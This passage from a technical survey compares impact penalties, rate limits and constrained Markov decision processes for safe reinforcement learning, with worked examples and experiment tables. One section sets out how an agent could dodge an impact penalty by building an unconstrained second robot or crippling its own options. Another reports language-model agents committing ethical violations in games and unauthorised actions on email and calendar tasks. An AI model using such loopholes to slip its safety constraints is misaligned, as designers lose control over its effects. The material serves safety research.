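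A strict penalty also rules out large benefits. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine asking a low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. The AI would refuse, because saving the planet is a very large impact. They suggest using two AIs, one to work out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, with each caring only about what happens if the other is off. Neither expects its coordinate alone to deflect the asteroid, so both can answer. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on. The example also suggests a weakness that impact penalties share with rate limits, since many low-impact AIs could have a large combined effect, just as many small steps can.

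### Tests on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models and let the weight adjust itself. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious fallback action. After each choice, the weight changes by much the same rule as in Li and van Kampen's flight controller:

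λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is 1 if the choice did harm and 0 if it didn't, and α is the target rate of harm. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful choice raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one choice in ten does harm.

They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations such as theft and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs, were:

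| Target | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the fallback action | 0% | 35.0 |

In this game, the agent could avoid about 40% of violations without losing any reward. In a second game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by 24%. The rate of harm also stayed close to its targets in a test on coding tasks.

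The games gave the method a large advantage. At every step, Sonnet 4.5 judged which action had the fewest violations, and that action was the fallback. Sonnet 4.5's judgements also determined the violation rate, so the rate leaves out any violations it missed. A deployed agent rarely has a fallback that someone has already checked.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's way varied with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, about 23%, their adjustable method earned 70 points and fixed-weight AUP earned 62. The fixed weight was too low in summer and too high in winter.

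Controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes. A 5% target might be acceptable for rude remarks in a game, but not for deleting databases. The method also responds only after it observes harm, so it can't prevent the first serious mistake.

Side effects are common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%.

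Relative reachability would probably miss many of these mistakes. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can still do nearly everything it could do before. A rate limit can't help either, because a change from one email address to another has no meaningful size to limit.

Some newer safeguards also address irreversible actions, but without calculating lost options. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that blocks an agent's tool calls if their effects are hard to reverse. It also describes labels that providers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The labels are only advisory, so a provider can get them wrong.

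### Getting a second robot to do it

An agent can sometimes avoid an impact penalty by building another agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example in which a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button.

The first robot assembles a second one and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Building it doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so the penalty is zero. The first robot then stands still forever. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty, so the penalty doesn't restrict what the second robot does.

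Rollouts don't necessarily close this gap. The first robot can program the second to behave well if the first follows the policy assumed in the rollout, and to act freely as soon as the first does anything else. An inaction baseline restricts the second robot somewhat more, but that robot can still gain abilities that the first would have been penalized for gaining.

A designer might try to count the second robot's abilities as well, but would then have to define a subagent. The first robot could also get the blue button pressed by rolling a boulder towards it, and a boulder has no abilities to measure. The underlying problem is that an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions. A robot that first made itself unable to turn could walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer turn to press it.

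This is a thought experiment. Agents in the gridworld tests above had no parts to build a second robot with, so those tests couldn't have revealed the problem. A rate limit has the same weakness, since a limiter on one robot's motors doesn't limit another robot's.

### The information each method needs

| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | The last action delivered |
| Relative reachability | How easily the agent can get from each state to every other, and what would happen if it did nothing |
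| AUP | Learned values for each auxiliary goal, plus a model of the world to catch delayed effects |
| Overman and Bayati's method | The overseers' scores, a safe fallback and a record of which choices did harm |

The small grid with the box has 240 states, counting the positions of both the agent and the box, so relative reachability involves 57,600 pairs of states. SafeLife has billions of states, so the full calculation is impossible there. AUP needs only one set of learned values per goal. In SafeLife, learning these values and training the agent took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for an agent without a penalty.

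Those values also take time to become useful. Turner and colleagues point out that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training, whereas a hard rate limit applies from the first step. A designer can use both, but they may work against each other. In the grid with the box, the rate limit forces pauses that make the detour four steps longer than the direct route instead of two, so the weight needed to protect the box doubles from 2.67 to 5.33.

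## How do constrained Markov decision processes compare with rate limits?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the average harm an agent does, while a rate limit caps how much its action can change at each step. A policy can therefore satisfy a CMDP's constraint and still occasionally cause a disaster, and one that always obeys a rate limit can still do harm constantly. The usual training methods for CMDPs also let the policy violate the constraint while it is learning.

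### A budget for expected cost

The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the usual formulation. The agent receives a cost at each step as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget d. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, with later steps counting for less in both. For an insulin pump, the cost might be 1 for every hour in which the patient's glucose is below 70, with a budget of one hour a day.

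If there are only a few states and actions, and the effect of each action on the state is known exactly, linear programming finds the best policy. An agent that controls a robot or treats a patient has to learn its policy by trial and error.

### Learning the price of harm

The Lagrangian method replaces the budget with a price on harm, called the multiplier and written λ. Training repeats three steps:

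1. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
2. Update the price: λ_(k+1) = max(0, λ_k + η(J_C − d)).
3. Adjust the policy to increase J − λJ_C.

The flight controller with constrained action increments used the same kind of update.

Suppose a policy with an average cost of x can earn at most 8x − x² points, and the cost budget is 1. If each unit of cost carries a penalty of λ points, the best average cost is 4 − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. The right penalty is 6, because it makes the best average cost exactly 1. Let η be 2, and suppose each round of training moves the policy's average cost halfway to the best cost at the current penalty.

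| Round | Price λ | Best cost at that price | Policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 7.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 5.31 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 5.31 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The penalty reaches 6 in the first round, but the policy is still over budget, so the penalty keeps rising. By round 4 the policy is so cautious that it earns 2.4 points instead of the 7 it could earn within the budget. The penalty then falls too far, and in round 8 the policy is over budget again.

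Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain this behaviour in terms of control engineering. The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) is a running total of past violations, so it lags behind the policy's current cost. An aircraft controller that adds up past errors can overshoot for much the same reason.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduce the overshoot by adding two terms to the penalty weight, one based on the current violation and the other on how fast the constrained quantity is changing. But this gives designers more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) points out.

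Zhang and colleagues go further by estimating how other influences, such as noise and changes in the policy, affect the cost, and adjusting the penalty to account for them. Their method also tightens the cost limit gradually, starting from the policy's initial cost. They measured how often each method broke the constraint during training on two simulated driving tasks.

| Task and training algorithm | Plain multiplier | Stooke and colleagues' method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
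|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The new method helped in every row, though only slightly in the last, and some results varied widely between runs. Even the best combination broke the constraint 29% of the time. That rate may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a policy that learns on real patients.

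### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method from Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep the policy within its budget throughout training. It calculates a new multiplier for each update instead of adjusting the previous one. It also keeps each update within a trust region, because its estimate of the new policy's cost is reliable only for policies close to the current one.

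They prove that after an update the expected cost is at most

d + √(2D) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where D is the radius of the trust region and γ is the discount factor. The remaining term, ε, is the largest difference, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected future cost.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, D is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The bound then allows the policy to exceed its budget by 140, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, D would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, has the same problem when γ is close to 1.

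The version of CPO used in practice doesn't quite have this guarantee either. It solves an approximation of the exact problem and estimates costs from a limited number of runs, so an update can push the policy over its cost limit. If no allowed update would bring the policy back under the limit at once, CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also create a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the agent's cost.

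In tests, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) usually stayed closer to the constraint limit than a Lagrangian method did. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The Lagrangian policy roughly met the constraint until the robot learned to run, and then violations rose sharply. With a fixed penalty, the robot ignored the constraint at a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

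Later comparisons are less favourable to CPO. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering many robots and tasks, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, while methods based on CPO kept more of the reward but were less safe on complex robots. But in *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian version of TRPO had the most constraint violations of any method on the one-legged Hopper, which let it earn more reward.

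### What an average can hide

A policy that meets its budget exactly can still be dangerous, because the budget limits only the average over many episodes. All three of these policies meet a budget of 1.

| Cost | Average | Average of the worst 5% of episodes | Average of the worst 1% | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in one episode in 100 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
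| 10,000 in one episode in 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |

A limit on average harm can favor a policy that causes much more harm in some episodes than in others. Suppose a cautious way of doing a task earns 10 points and causes no harm, and a fast way earns 14 points and causes 4 units of harm. If the limit is an average of 1 unit per episode, the best policy that mixes the two uses the fast way in a quarter of episodes. It earns 11 points on average, but every fast episode causes four times as much harm as the average limit.

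Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Sauté RL* when they trained policies to balance a simulated double pendulum. The policies trained with CPO and with a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

A rate limit has the opposite weakness. Liao and colleagues' humanoids stayed within their rate limit but still fell often. If a fall has a cost of 1, a CMDP with a budget of 0.1 would rule out any policy that falls in more than a tenth of attempts. A rate limit would not rule out a policy for falling, because it only restricts how fast actions change.

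### Limiting the worst episodes

One way to narrow the gap is to put the budget on the worst episodes instead of all of them. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − α of episodes. Sootla and colleagues write it as

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of [ν + E(max(X − ν, 0)) / (1 − α)],

where X is the cost of an episode. With α = 0.99, a budget of 1 rules out the second and third policies in the table. But CVaR is still an average. It gives both of those policies a score of 100, although one is capable of a disaster 100 times as large.

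Sootla and colleagues' method aims to keep every episode within budget. It adds the unspent budget to the state, much as a rate limit requires adding the last action to the state. Each step's cost reduces the unspent budget, and once that budget is negative, the agent gets a large penalty at every step. They prove that if the penalty is infinite, the best policy stays within budget with probability 1, provided some policy can do so.

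In practice the penalty has to be finite. Raising it from 0 to 100 made violations rarer on the double pendulum, but at 10,000 and above they became more common again, probably because such large penalties disrupted training. On a simpler pendulum, policies trained with this method stayed within the budget in every test run, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

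### Correcting each action

A state-wise constraint is a limit that must hold at every step, such as a maximum temperature in a data centre. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) argues that CPO is unsuitable for such limits because it controls only the expected cost. The paper instead proposes a safety layer, a simple safety filter that checks one step ahead.

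The layer predicts the next value of the temperature, or whatever else needs a limit, as

c′ = c + g · a,

where c is the current value, a is the action and g measures the effect of each part of the action. A neural network learns g from past data. If the policy's action a would take c′ above the limit c_max, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't:

a* = a − g · max(0, (c + g · a − c_max) / (g · g)).

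Suppose two machines heat a room that is now at 26 degrees, with a limit of 27. The policy requests power settings of 0.6 and 0.8, and g is (2, 1). The predicted temperature is 28, which is 1 degree too high, so the layer lowers the settings to 0.2 and 0.6, which brings the prediction down to 27.

A rate limit can undo this correction. If the previous settings were also 0.6 and 0.8 and each can change by at most 0.1, they can drop only to 0.5 and 0.7, and the room reaches 27.7 degrees. The designer would have to make the layer act earlier, as with the car whose braking force took time to build up.

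Dalal and colleagues report no violations during the policy's training in their simulations. However, they first trained the prediction model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever it broke a constraint. A real operator could avoid those early violations by using existing records, if those records were varied enough. The formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time and that one or a few steps are enough to prevent a violation.

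*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer filter that learns which actions would leave the agent able to stay safe afterward. On two simulated tasks, one of them a two-legged walker, the filter reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with other safe-learning methods. However, filters that restrict a policy to an estimated safe set can be too cautious. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that they often lead to low rewards as well as low safety costs.

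### Writing a rate limit as a cost

A designer can turn a rate limit into a CMDP by adding the last action to the state and assigning a cost of 1 whenever the action changes by more than δ. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the policy may make one oversized change every ten episodes, and that change can be as large as the action range allows. Making the cost equal to the excess over δ only partly solves this. If δ is 0.1, a jump of 0.6 has a cost of 0.5, so the same budget allows one such jump every five episodes.

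With a budget of zero, violations must have zero probability, because the cost is never negative. But this makes training awkward. The theory of Lagrangian methods usually assumes Slater's condition, which *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) describes as the existence of a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare. No policy can have a cost below zero, so the condition fails. The Lagrange multiplier can also only increase, since the measured cost is never under budget. Clipping imposes the same limit from the first step of training, without a multiplier to learn.

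The CMDP version has the advantage of allowing a rare fast change when the reward is high enough, which could be useful in an emergency. But unless the designer adds a rule to reserve those changes for emergencies, the policy will use them wherever they earn the most reward.

### When the patient changes

A policy that meets its budget in training may exceed it in use if conditions change. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated diabetes patients. They trained policies with eight CMDP methods, using one patient for each combination of age group and type of treatment, then tested each policy on nine new patients over seven simulated days. The table shows, for five of the methods, the percentage of time that glucose was between 70 and 180.

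| Method | Training patient | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% |

Seven of the eight methods did worse on new patients, by 8 to 13 percentage points, and none reached the team's 80% target. The eighth, PCPO, avoided a drop only because it had already failed in training. Training on more than one patient would probably have made the drops smaller.

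The team then added a filter that predicts each new patient's glucose over the next two hours and makes the policy less likely to choose an action that looks unsafe. For type 2 patients with pumps, the filter raised time in range by 14.2 points for PPO with a multiplier and 13.5 points for CPO. For type 2 patients without pumps, the gain for PPO was only 4.5 points, and glucose became more variable.

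A filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low. It then recommended food, which raised glucose again. A cap on active insulin might have prevented some of this.

For robust training, Wang and colleagues require the policy to meet its budget under every model in a chosen set, not just the training model. This protects only against changes that the set includes. It also makes the problem harder to solve, because there may no longer be a penalty weight that leads to the best policy.

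### When to use both

A rate limit is most useful alongside a CMDP when the cost function might omit a harm. If an insulin pump's cost function counts only the hours when glucose is below 70, a policy that keeps glucose at 300 has no cost. Delayed harm is also easy to miss. Kwon and colleagues calculate their cost from predicted glucose because current readings don't yet show the combined effect of several recent doses. Because a rate limit doesn't depend on a list of harms, it can slow harms that nobody thought of, but it can't stop them.

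In the experiments so far, researchers have mostly combined CMDPs with filters. Kwon and colleagues' filter helped most of the policies they trained with CMDP methods, and the filter on Zhang and Mi's sepsis policy removed nearly all the remaining violations. The flight controller operated under a hard rate limit, but its budget limited changes in the command rather than harm. None of these experiments shows how much a rate limit adds to a policy that already has a budget for harm.

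If a designer does combine them, the rate limit should apply during training, because it can make the budget impossible to meet. If the patient on a dose of 0.2 suddenly needs 0.9 once in every episode, a limit of δ = 0.1 causes 2.1 units of harm through delay alone. No policy can then meet a budget of 1, and the Lagrange multiplier grows without bound. With δ = 0.2, the harm from delay falls to 0.9, so the budget can be met. A harm budget can therefore help a designer choose δ by showing which values are too small.
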